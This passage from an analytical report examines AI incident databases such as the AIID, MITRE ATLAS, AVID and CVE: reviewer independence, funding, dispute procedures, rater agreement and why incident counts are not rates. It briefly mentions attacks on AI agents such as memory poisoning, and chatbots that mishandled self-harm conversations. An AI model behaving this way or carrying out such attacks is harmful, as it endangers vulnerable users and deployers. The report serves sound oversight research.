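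It would help if coders recorded whether each source presents a risk as observed or anticipated. They could still follow the source's wording and would not have to verify whether the risk had occurred. Weidinger's 2022 paper labelled every risk this way, and the risk of false information in medicine or law was already "observed". Slattery and colleagues built their domain taxonomy from that paper but left the distinction out of both their taxonomies. The label would need a date, because a risk that was only anticipated in 2022 may have happened many times since.

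## Who reviews submissions, and how independent are they?

The choice of reviewers matters as well as the tests they apply, because some reviewers are under more pressure than others. A reviewer at MIT has little to gain or lose by accepting another risk framework, but an entry in the AIID can embarrass a company, and an entry in MITRE ATLAS can help a security vendor sell its product.

An editor reviewing a submission may lack independence from the company it names, the person who submitted it, the database's funders, or the other editors. Suppose a customer sends an incident database a newspaper article about bad mortgage advice from her bank's chatbot. An editor who consults for the bank is not independent of the company, and an editor who is also the customer is not independent of the submitter. If a rival bank sponsors the database, the editor may not be independent of its funders. If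 a second editor reads the first one's verdict before forming a view, the two are not independent of each other, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

The table compares what five databases publish about their reviewers. An organisation with a "None found" entry may still follow a rule it has not published.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | AVID | MITRE ATLAS | MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
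| Who decides | Two listed editors | Reviewers, not named | None found | MITRE; reviewers not named | Project team |
| How many people see a submission | At least one | None found | None found | None found | At least one; the core team sees unclear cases |
| Who pays | A research institute, foundations, donors and sponsors | Paying members, at least at one time | None found; a non-profit runs it | MITRE, with help from member companies | None found; MIT hosts it |
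| Conflict-of-interest rule | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Appeal route | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Record of rejections | None found | None found | None found | None found | Yes |

MIT's is the only one of these databases with a public record of rejections, but it needs one least. A framework that is wrongly rejected gets somewhat less attention, while wrongly accepting an incident can damage somebody's reputation.

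### The people behind the AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit, exists to run the AIID. Its board has three voting members, according to the AI Incident Database. Patrick Hall teaches machine learning at George Washington University and works with consultancies on fair lending and AI risk. Heather Frase, who co-wrote the CSET report on incident reporting, runs the company Veraitech and advises Virginia Tech on testing AI. Kristian Hammond is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who co-founded the AI company Narrative Science.

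None of their biographies mentions a current job at a large AI developer, which is reassuring. But Hall's consulting work could bring him into contact with companies named in the database, and readers have no list of his clients to check. The biography of Helen Toner, an emeritus member with no governing role, is also out of date. It still lists her as a director of OpenAI, although she left that board in November 2023.

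The site lists only two people who edit incidents: Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, and Sean McGregor, the executive director. They also wrote the guide that they apply. The board does not edit incidents. The team was larger in May 2023, when four editors, two staff and two volunteers, described their work. Atherton and colleagues explained then that half of the active editors had earned their positions by submitting many good incidents. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, McGregor credited Atherton as the only member of the editing team.

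Recruiting editors from among the best submitters makes sense for a small charity, because they already know the rules. But it also means that an editor may review submissions that are largely their own. Atherton has 902 new incidents on the site's leaderboard, roughly half of the incident numbers the AIID has issued. All anonymous submitters together have 156, and Khoa Lam, a former editor, has 93.

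Because there are so few editors, Atherton has probably accepted many of the incidents he proposed. Readers have some protection, since every incident has a public source and anyone can check whether it supports the entry. Newspaper editors can also decide to print stories they found themselves. Still, a person who has spent an hour researching an event will tend to think it belongs in the database. McGregor summarizes the process as "Submitted by anyone" and "Reviewed by Humans", but one person often seems to submit and review the same incident.

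The guide does not require a second reader in such cases. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to seek a review when they cannot work out whether an event is already on file, but an editor who feels sure can proceed alone. They also set no rule for when editors should recuse themselves. They warn of five biases, such as judging with hindsight or applying one culture's assumptions everywhere, but do not list financial or professional ties. Editors must consider whether a source's author has an interest in the story, but the guide sets no similar check on editors.

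A strict recusal rule would be hard to follow with two editors, because if both had some tie to a company, nobody would be left to decide. McGregor has worked for the research institute that supports the AIID, leads a group at the industry consortium MLCommons, and belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts. Disclosure would be more practical. An editor could mention a relevant tie in the editor's note and ask the other editor to read any self-submitted entry that accuses a private individual.

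The editors know even less about some submitters. The AIID accepts anonymous submissions, so a company could send in bad news about a competitor without anyone noticing. The public source limits the damage because the company cannot invent the event, but it can influence which true events the editors see. Under the AI Incident Database's *利用規約*, the Japanese version of its terms of use, people who post content promise that it is accurate and agree to cover the Collaborative's legal costs if it leads to a claim. These terms might make an employee hesitate to report an employer under their own name.

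### Who pays the AI Incident Database

The largest visible supporter is the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. Its announcement, *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*, describes the partnership as a way to advance the database and prevent public harm. The AIID's site lists four engineers as affiliated with DSRI. An older version of the same page listed three of them as engineers with the Collaborative. Hammond's safety research centre at Northwestern receives money from Underwriters Laboratories, so the UL name is connected with both the board and the engineering.

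Foundations have also contributed. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $100,000 to maintain the database. Cause IQ, which compiles data on charities, lists $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation for the same purpose. Kit Harris, the Collaborative's contact at the philanthropic adviser Longview, was once a board observer and advised it on strategy. Observers don't vote, but someone who advises donors can have influence without a vote.

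The Collaborative's own tax records don't fully show its finances. Cause IQ lists no revenue for 2023 and no pay for the two officers named. This is probably because the Collaborative reports its expenses through another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, as Granted AI notes in its profile. The arrangement is legal and common among small charities, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much the AIID depends on any one funder.

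Foundations that worry about AI may prefer a database with many incidents, but they have no obvious interest in whether a particular law firm or robotaxi company appears in it. They therefore probably put little pressure on individual decisions.

The newer sponsors work in fields closer to the database's subject. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, explained that heavy traffic had sharply raised hosting costs in December 2025, and that foundations seemed a poor fit for funding routine maintenance. The database had reached over 400,000 active users that year. He proposed a one-year trial of sponsorship by AI safety and compliance organisations, led by Trustible.ai. Sponsors would get early and guaranteed access to the data, joint branding opportunities, and "direct input into the development of the database".

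That last benefit could be harmless, since a sponsor might ask for a better search tool or a new data format, which would help everyone. But "development" could also cover which kinds of incident the editors look for, and *Funding the AIID* lists adding new incidents under dataset development. Compliance companies sell protection against AI failures, so they benefit from frequent and frightening incidents. They may also have clients who would rather not appear in the database. A one-sentence public statement that sponsors have no say over individual entries would remove most of the doubt.

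### How to contest an entry

Suppose the bank in the earlier example thinks the AIID's entry on its chatbot is wrong. It can write to the editors, or submit an article or public statement giving its side, which the editors may attach to the incident. The site also has a page of flagged incidents. But the bank will not find a published procedure that specifies who considers its complaint, how long this takes, or whether anyone other than the original editor looks at it.

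The terms of use give a newspaper that objects to the copying of its article a clearer remedy than they give a person whom the article wrongly accuses. The owner of a copied article can send a formal takedown notice to a named agent, and whoever posted the article can send a counter-notice to have it restored. The terms list what each notice must contain.

The terms also require disputes to go through negotiation and then binding arbitration in Los Angeles. This applies to disputes arising from the terms, so a company probably could not use it to challenge an entry, particularly if it had never agreed to them. The Collaborative may remove content at its discretion but accepts no duty to do so. The *Contact and Follow* page of its AI Incident Database lists an address for potential collaborators and a way to report software bugs, but no separate channel for corrections.

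No formal dispute between a named company and the AIID's editors seems to be on public record. The nearest case is the entry about Cruise and the ambulance, where editors changed the title after later reports cleared the company of fault. Atherton and McGregor want corrections made openly. But if someone asks for a correction and gets no answer, their only other option within the organisation is to write to the board.

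### Stricter rules for labels than for incidents

The Collaborative has a written neutrality rule for a different decision. Outside groups can propose taxonomies for labelling incidents, and the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (30 May 2025) sets out how to judge them. The policy is on a test version of the site, whose menu links to it. The live site's menu does not, so it is unclear how prominent the Collaborative wants the policy to be.

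Under the policy, the people doing the classifying should have established expertise in AI safety, ethics, incidents, reliability or risk. They should base the taxonomy on research or substantial industry experience and explain how they developed its categories. The Collaborative strongly prefers peer review or academic validation. Definitions must be clear enough to resolve disagreements about how to classify a case. The categories must fit incidents already in the database and must not substantially duplicate an existing taxonomy.

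Under the neutrality principle, taxonomies should avoid political or ideological bias, describe incidents without blaming the parties involved, and not promote particular products or platforms. A compliance company could propose a taxonomy, since industry experience counts as a qualification, but it could not reasonably include a category such as "failures preventable with our software".

The Collaborative also prefers groups that will maintain their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents, and it requires licensing that lets other people reuse the results. Groups that commit to continuing to classify incidents may be invited to join the AIID's decision processes, but the policy does not specify which decisions they would share in or who has the final say on a proposed taxonomy.

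It is odd to scrutinize labels this closely when the decision to include an incident can depend on one editor. Researchers can switch from a biased taxonomy to another, but that won't correct bias in which incidents were included, because every taxonomy on the site covers the same ones. The Collaborative could start developing a conflict-of-interest rule for editors by adapting its own neutrality principle.

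### Companies inside ATLAS

MITRE works much more closely with industry. In 2024 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre with corporate members, set up the Secure AI project so members could help improve ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter name sixteen companies that contributed to the phase that ended in spring 2026. Five are banks, including Citigroup and Lloyds, and another is the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. Others include AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet, which sell security products or services, and Microsoft, which sells security and AI.

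The project contributed to more than 45 new or updated techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies and over 10 mitigations (defenses against attacks). It also built the workflow through which outsiders propose additions, and helped produce the first in a series of rapid reports on new incidents.

MITRE would struggle to learn about attacks without help from industry. Attackers rarely publish their methods, and victims often don't disclose the attacks. A security company that monitors thousands of customers may see a new attack months before a journalist hears of it, and a bank knows which attacks have reached its own systems. Reviewers with no industry contacts would be independent but poorly informed.

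The catalogue could come to match what vendors sell. Security companies often advertise how many of MITRE's techniques their products can detect. A vendor whose tool detects poisoned memory in AI agents benefits if ATLAS lists memory poisoning as a technique, and benefits more if ATLAS splits it into three sub-techniques. The effect could be even stronger for mitigations, because listing a type of defence is close to recommending that people buy it.

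A company that contributes to a database can help define the problem that its own product solves. Zenity, for example, sells security for AI agents and has announced that it worked with MITRE on fourteen techniques for attacking such agents. The techniques may all be excellent, since Zenity's researchers had demonstrated attacks of this kind and few other people knew as much about them.

Several things limit the risk that vendors will use submissions to promote their products. Banks and hospitals buy security tools, so they have good reason to object to techniques that exist only to sell those tools. The maturity labels also help, because a vendor that has only demonstrated an attack cannot honestly claim the "realized" label for it. There is no public evidence that MITRE has accepted a technique as a favour to a vendor.

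Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence, though. Cunningham and Dotter credit the sixteen companies as a group and don't say which company proposed what, or who at MITRE made the final decisions. MITRE already names contributors, and often their employers, on ATT&CK's technique pages. Doing the same throughout ATLAS would give contributors credit and let readers see when a technique came from a company that sells the remedy.

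### Databases that say less about their reviewers

AIAAIC describes its repository as independent and in the public interest. People who report an incident or controversy through AIAAIC's form must give their real names, and AIAAIC promises to review each submission against its user guide and keep the report confidential. Reviewers can therefore ask whether a submitter has an interest in the case, which AIID editors cannot do with an anonymous submission. The public cannot check for such interests because it never learns who the submitter was.

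Some of AIAAIC's money has come from its readers. An undated description in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* mentions "Premium Members" who could filter entries by their impacts. Many small subscriptions are a safer source of income than one large sponsor, because no single subscriber can threaten the budget, but readers who aren't members get a less useful database.

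AVID belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit. Its 2026 additions included failures reported by Wiz and Mindgard, which sell security services, and by The Browser Company, which makes web browsers. Majumdar names these sources openly and also describes a tool that drafts a complete submission from a single web address. The tool saves people a long form, but it makes the reviewer more important, because software may have written the submission and nobody may have checked it. AVID does not explain who that reviewer is.

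The MIT risk repository's reviewers are academics, mostly at the university's FutureTech group, and some work jointly with the University of Queensland, according to MIT FutureTech's *Team* page. McGregor is also an adviser there, according to MIT FutureTech's *Sean McGregor* profile, and he helped draft the OECD's definitions. Because the same few people have shaped several of these resources, agreement among the AIID, the OECD and MIT about what matters is weaker evidence than agreement among three groups that had never worked together.

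A security vendor can also run a registry by itself. Enkrypt AI, which sells tools for securing AI systems, invites the public to report failures of AI agents to its Agent Incident Registry. According to Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* (2026), the company fetches the source, quotes the sentence that confirms the event, and then codes and numbers the record. It sets aside anything it cannot verify. This is a respectable standard of evidence, and stricter than the AIID's in requiring a confirming quotation for every record, but it doesn't make the reviewer independent. The company still decides where to look, and readers can't be sure it would record a failure of its own product as readily as a competitor's.

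### How CVE lets companies judge their own products

The CVE Program, which lists software flaws, often lets the company named in a submission decide first whether to include it, whereas the AIID keeps that company out of the decision.

The program has several hundred *CVE Numbering Authorities*, each of which can assign numbers and publish records within a defined scope. Many are software companies, such as Microsoft, that cover their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams, security researchers or bug-bounty services, which pay people for finding flaws. One of these services, huntr, specialises in open-source AI software.

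A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's product normally reports it to that company if the company is an authority. The company confirms the flaw, assigns a number, and ideally publishes the record with a fix. If the company refuses or doesn't respond, the researcher can go to another authority whose scope covers the product, or to an authority of last resort. "Root" organisations supervise the authorities, and two top-level roots, MITRE and the American cybersecurity agency CISA, supervise the roots.

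Letting vendors assign ID numbers to flaws in their own products is a conflict of interest. The program accepts it partly because of the workload. It published more than 40,000 records in 2024, far more than a central office could investigate. The vendor also has the source code, knows which versions contain the flaw, and has to write the fix. A vendor that was excluded might refuse to cooperate, and customers would then learn about flaws before they could fix them.

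Outsiders can make serious mistakes too. In 2023 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that someone had obtained a CVE number for an old bug in it. The US government's vulnerability database initially gave the bug a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected that it was an ordinary bug with no effect on security, and the database later cut the rating to 3.3. In early 2024 the project became a CVE numbering authority, which lets it decide first on new vulnerability claims about its own code.

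Someone who disagrees with a record first contacts the authority that issued it, and can then appeal to the root above that authority and finally to a top-level root. If the program rejects the record, its number stays on the list with a notice not to use it. If the parties cannot agree and the evidence is inconclusive, the record can remain with a "disputed" tag, usually with a short account of the objection.

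### A disputed flaw in AI software

The best-documented dispute over an AI-related entry went through this system and concerned Ray, an open-source program that the company Anyscale develops for spreading AI work across many computers. In 2023 security researchers reported that anyone who could reach one of Ray's interfaces over a network could run commands without a password. Anyscale replied that this was intentional, because its instructions told customers to run Ray only inside a tightly controlled network. The flaw received the number CVE-2023-48022, with a "disputed" tag and a note of Anyscale's position.

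In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the flaw for months to break into exposed Ray servers, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. It named the campaign ShadowRay. Oligo argued that the tag had made matters worse because some scanning tools ignored disputed flaws, so customers received no warning. MITRE later added ShadowRay to ATLAS as a case study.

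Both companies had a stake in the dispute. Anyscale had a reason to describe the missing password check as the customer's responsibility, and Oligo sells software that detects attacks of this kind. Still, marking the entry "disputed" worked better than removing it or ignoring the vendor's objection would have. Removal would have left defenders with no number under which to discuss the flaw, and if the program had ignored the objection, readers would not have learned that Ray was safer on a closed network. The main failure was that people and scanning tools treated "disputed" as "false".

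CVE's independence from its funders is weaker than its appeal system. Hundreds of authorities around the world were relying on a program funded by one American agency. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the program was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment.

The AIID could not copy CVE's numbering authorities, because companies have much less reason to record harms than flaws. A vendor that numbers a flaw is usually announcing a repair, but McGregor points out that a company that documents an injury may be creating evidence for the injured person's lawyer. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction while about two thousand similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. The difference in incentives also suggests that CVE's approach would suit AVID and ATLAS better than a database of harms to people.

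CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* summarises Dixon and Frase's proposal for an independent agency that would investigate significant incidents, much as transport safety boards investigate crashes. The agency would handle the hardest cases instead of the company or the volunteers. It could examine evidence that AIID editors never see, but it would need a law and a budget.

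The AIID could add a "disputed" tag when a named party gives specific reasons for objecting. It could attach the party's statement as a report and have a different editor from the one who accepted the submission decide whether the tag should stay. Companies would overuse the tag, as software vendors sometimes do, so the entry would have to remain visible and searchable during the dispute.

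## How consistent are the decisions, and what do they do to the counts?

Two impartial editors can disagree about whether to accept a submission. If this happens often, a database's contents and every total researchers calculate from them depend partly on who handled each submission.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two people reach the same decision. Suppose two editors independently judge the same 100 submissions:

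| | Second editor accepts | Second editor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First editor accepts | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First editor rejects | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 75 of the 100, so their agreement is 0.75. But some of this is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck. The first editor accepts 55% of submissions and the second accepts 50%. If their decisions had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the submissions and both would reject 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

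κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

The editors' agreement, measured by kappa, was halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1).

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of submissions. Suppose the editors still disagree on the same 25 cases, but both accept 70 and both reject only 5. Their raw agreement is still 0.75, but two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by accident, so chance agreement rises to 0.71 and kappa falls to about 0.14. A raw agreement figure therefore means little unless readers also know how many submissions each editor accepted.

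Research on AI incidents uses two other measures. *Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance and works with any number of judges. The *Jaccard index* measures how much two sets overlap by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. It does not correct for chance.

### Where editors are likely to disagree

Paeth and colleagues searched the more than 750 incidents in the AIID for cases where its editing rules were hard to apply. They found four recurring difficulties, and many of these cases involve more than one.

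The first is unclear timing. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal has no agreed start or end, and less famous cases often lack a start date too. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with companies' filings to American securities regulators. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents in its main comparison, the records had no start date for the harm, so it uses the date under which a database listed the incident.

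Repeated events cause trouble because editors may be unable to tell whether the same thing went wrong twice. The AIID has separate entries for two plainly different Tesla failures: one car allegedly braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up, and another car's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. But many crash reports lack the technical details needed to tell failures apart. Paeth and colleagues give translation errors as another example of this problem, including an offensive one by Facebook about a birthday ceremony for Thailand's king.

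Some harms are spread so widely across society that editors cannot identify a victim. The AIID's standard example is YouTube's alleged promotion of election-fraud videos to sceptical viewers. The editors chose to include such cases, although Paeth and colleagues think these are perhaps the hardest to compare with other incidents.

Finally, nobody outside a company can know some facts, and nobody at all can recover others. A chatbot's answer may depend on material that the user supplied and the company did not keep. One AIID entry from 2025 draws on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate that this entry and eleven related ones represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

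### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to measure how often editors agree on whether to accept a submission to the AIID, AIAAIC, AVID or MITRE ATLAS. Outsiders would struggle to run one, because these databases do not publish their rejections.

The only direct figure for consistency comes from the MIT risk repository, whose two reviewers agreed on 21 of their 23 trial documents, or 91%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can't be calculated from this figure alone because it also depends on how many documents each reviewer accepted. It would be about 0.83 if each accepted 11 of the 23, but about 0.62 if each accepted only three. The reviewers' task was also easier than an AIID editor's.

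For incidents, the nearest substitute is a study by Mengesha and colleagues, who asked people whether AIID entries fitted a precise definition and included borderline cases in the sample. Three people looked for cases where self-driving vehicles had caused injury or property damage, and their average kappa was 0.56. Four people looked for cases where chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and their average was 0.68. In both tests, people agreed well on whether the right kind of harm had occurred (0.80 and 0.87), but less on whether the case involved the right kind of system or user (0.67 and 0.51), which news stories often leave vague.

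These results show moderate agreement on a fairly narrow question. The samples were small, and every entry had already passed the AIID's own test. Agreement on raw submissions could be lower, because the AIID's definition of harm is much broader, or higher, because many submissions may be easy to decide.

Researchers have published more about agreement on labels. The teams that label AIID incidents under the CSET harm taxonomy refined their definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions that focused annotators on the essential details. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience. They give no figure for the variation, but the data for calculating one probably exists, because the AIID has a separate page for an individual annotator's labels.

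For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two team members independently labelled incidents involving children. The team measured their agreement on 150 of the incidents before settling the differences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones.

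Their most relevant result is a kappa of 0.58 on a yes-or-no label for cases where the reports could not confirm that harm had fully occurred. Editors make a similar judgement when they separate incidents from issues at the AIID and incidents from hazards at the OECD, so they may well disagree about as often.

Written rules are also not always followed in practice. Jiao and colleagues required each report to contain enough detail to assign a category of harm, yet two of their 1,331 incidents have no harm category. They disclose this, but few databases publish enough for anyone to run the same check.

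In a smaller test for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five AI security incidents, and their tags had an average overlap of 0.71 on the Jaccard index. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. Mengesha and colleagues found high agreement on harm, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because the judges in their tests had a definition that named the harm in advance. People seem to find it easier to recognise a specified harm than to decide what kind of harm an incident involves.

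### How consistently do experts score security flaws?

Computer security has better evidence on a related judgement, how severe a software flaw is. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst chooses values for eight properties of the flaw, and a formula turns them into a severity score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, each of whom scored four of eight items from written descriptions.

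The survey focused on three properties that experienced users had called troublesome, so it shows the system's weak points more than its average performance. Participants agreed least on "scope", which records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws tested, about 60% chose one answer and 40% the other. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins. Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.04 to 0.08 for scope, and anything up to 0.20 is considered very poor.

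Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same items again, along with two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% changed the severity rating of at least one of the two repeated items. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, which is still a lot given that the flaws were the same.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. The benefit of consulting documentation is encouraging for databases with a detailed guide, provided that editors use it while deciding a case.

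Rating two of the eight items was similar to deciding whether to accept them, because many security people do not regard them as vulnerabilities. In one, a web server reveals which version of its software it runs. This helps an attacker look up known flaws but does no damage itself. About 9% of participants rated its severity "none", while the most common rating was "medium", so they disagreed partly about whether it counted as a vulnerability.

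CVSS users typically spend about five minutes on a score, and an AIID editor may well spend longer on a difficult submission. But CVSS gives "scope" a written definition and worked examples, and "a consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience" is unlikely to be much clearer. The follow-up survey is probably the more useful warning for the AIID. The database lists only two editors, which limits disagreement between colleagues, but one editor could decide the same kind of case differently in January and October without anyone noticing.

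### How editing decisions change the totals

If AIID editors had given each family in the Dutch benefits scandal its own entry, the scandal's entries could have outnumbered all the others in the database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unsettled the question of how many incidents to count when a failure recurs, or when one model harms people in many separate deployments.

The AIID's variant and campaign rules give editors some guidance, but its entries still differ enormously in scale. At least nine recent errors in court documents each have their own entry, while Discord's mistaken bans of more than 8,000 users share one. A chart of entries would therefore make court errors look like the bigger problem, even though the bans may have affected more people.

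A company's total also depends on how editors handle names. Suppose the AIID lists 30 incidents under a company's current name and 12 under its former name, with four listed under both. If an editor merges the two names, the company's total rises to 38 and may overtake a rival's, although no new incident has occurred. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and advise them to record the date they downloaded the data. The merging tool suggests pairs with similar spellings, and editors cannot reverse a merge through the ordinary interface, so a mistaken merge could distort a company's total for some time.

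Researchers may also disagree with the database about a company's role. In one case, hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, and the AIID lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues instead followed the EU's AI Act, under which someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. They reassigned these roles throughout their data, so a researcher who used the AIID's labels would get different totals.

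Changes to the rules can create false trends. Version 2 of the AIID guide added or expanded standard labels for AI coding assistants, for AI agents and for privacy as a harmed interest. Atherton and McGregor apply the guide to new entries by default and do not require editors who open an old entry to research its missing system labels. The number of incidents labelled "AI coding assistants" could therefore jump after October 2026 only because editors had started using the label. Outside groups also supply labels, but none of their taxonomies covers the whole database.

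What counts as an incident has also changed. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots that had mishandled conversations about self-harm and found 12 matches for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests in which researchers had got chatbots to give dangerous answers, and three described a general pattern. By default, Version 2 excludes tests without a victim and untraceable patterns, so an editor today might file half of the 12 as issues. If the old entries aren't reclassified, 2025 will show more incidents than a later year with the same events.

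### Which harms reach a database

Even perfectly consistent editors can judge only the reports that reach them. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope.

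Small disadvantages at each stage multiply. Suppose one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, and another has a 50% chance. The first has a 53% chance of becoming an entry and the second less than 2%, so the database would contain about 34 of the first kind for every one of the second, even if the two were equally common.

A shocking reply from an American chatbot is an example of the first kind of harm, because the user can post a screenshot within minutes. For the second kind, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal and can't afford to investigate. No journalist hears of it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone notices the pattern.

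Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news. They also list press freedom and access to courts among the influences on coverage, so a country may have few entries because exposing a harm there is dangerous. They tell editors to search local outlets and other languages when feasible. Atherton's work on Kosovo shows that this succeeds, but also how much a country's total can depend on one editor's attention.

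Public attention also affects the counts. Most AI incident data comes from citizens such as journalists and academics. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, consider citizen reporting less consistent than mandatory or voluntary reporting, because it tends to peak when a subject is new or interesting and then drop. The hundredth false citation in a court filing is less newsworthy than the first, so coverage could fall while the problem grows. Citizen reports would still be hard to replace at present. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their main comparison.

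The AIID also relies on a small group of submitters. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions (84%). Most submitted articles they happened to read, although some used keyword alerts or translation software. The database's coverage therefore depends on what those people read. It also depends on how many submissions the editors have time to process, so a month with few new incidents may only mean that the editors were busy.

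### What happens when researchers compare databases?

In the first half of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor covers more news than human editors could read, but it also counts some events more than once. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so an article about a crash and a report on the lawsuit six months later can become two incidents.

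Mengesha and colleagues read the matches for chatbots and self-harm in both databases and separated individual cases from general stories. They also removed duplicates from the OECD monitor's matches.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 | Nearly tenfold |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | Threefold |
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | Sixfold |
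| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | Threefold |

In the raw totals for 2025, the OECD's monitor had more than six times as many cases as the AIID, but after cleaning it had half as many. Both databases show a threefold rise, but the numbers are so small that the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The researchers also searched the two databases differently, filtering the OECD's results by country, type of system and harm before examining them.

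Larger studies combine the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues took records from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, checked that the OECD's cases involved actual harm, merged duplicates, and counted each event or continuing episode once. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. Several months earlier, the monitor had listed about 3,000 more than those 6,129, so the rest must have failed the harm check, fallen outside the period, or matched another record.

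Each database's share of the incidents varies by subject. Of the 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected on children, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. A researcher who used the AIID alone would have had a small and possibly unusual sample, while one who relied on the OECD's monitor would have had counts that depended on how its software decides what is a separate event.

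These figures don't show how many events the databases have in common. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) measures overlap directly for a related kind of database, registers that list the AI systems governments use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Norway's national register and a European collection shared 48 Norwegian systems, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.245. Those 48 were 74% of the European collection's Norwegian systems but only 27% of the national register's. This was the largest overlap in the study, and a French comparison had an index of only 0.093.

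Government registers of AI systems overlap little, even though governments know which systems they have bought. Incident databases depend on what the press reports, so a researcher should not assume that one database contains most of the incidents in another.

### Why a count is not an accident rate

To turn a count into a rate, someone has to divide it by the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Self-driving cars are a good example because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 qualifying reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a rise of 90%. They estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million over the same period, so reported crashes per million miles fell from around 9.4 to around 5.4.

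Their 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and several companies may report the same crash. But the fall would disappear only if the true mileage were as low as about 108 million, far below their estimate. The result doesn't show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, because that comparison would require a rate for human drivers under the same reporting rules.

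Chatbots are harder because nobody outside the companies can count the conversations. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot gave an inadequate or harmful response in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The AIID's matches rose sixfold over the same period, while on these estimates the number of conversations with a bad response rose by about 70% and their share fell from 60% to a third.

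The estimates are based on the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. This may be badly wrong for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. But even if the estimates are far off, the AIID's 12 matches would still be a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the total. Most of the conversations were private, and the press heard mainly about those that ended in a death or a lawsuit.

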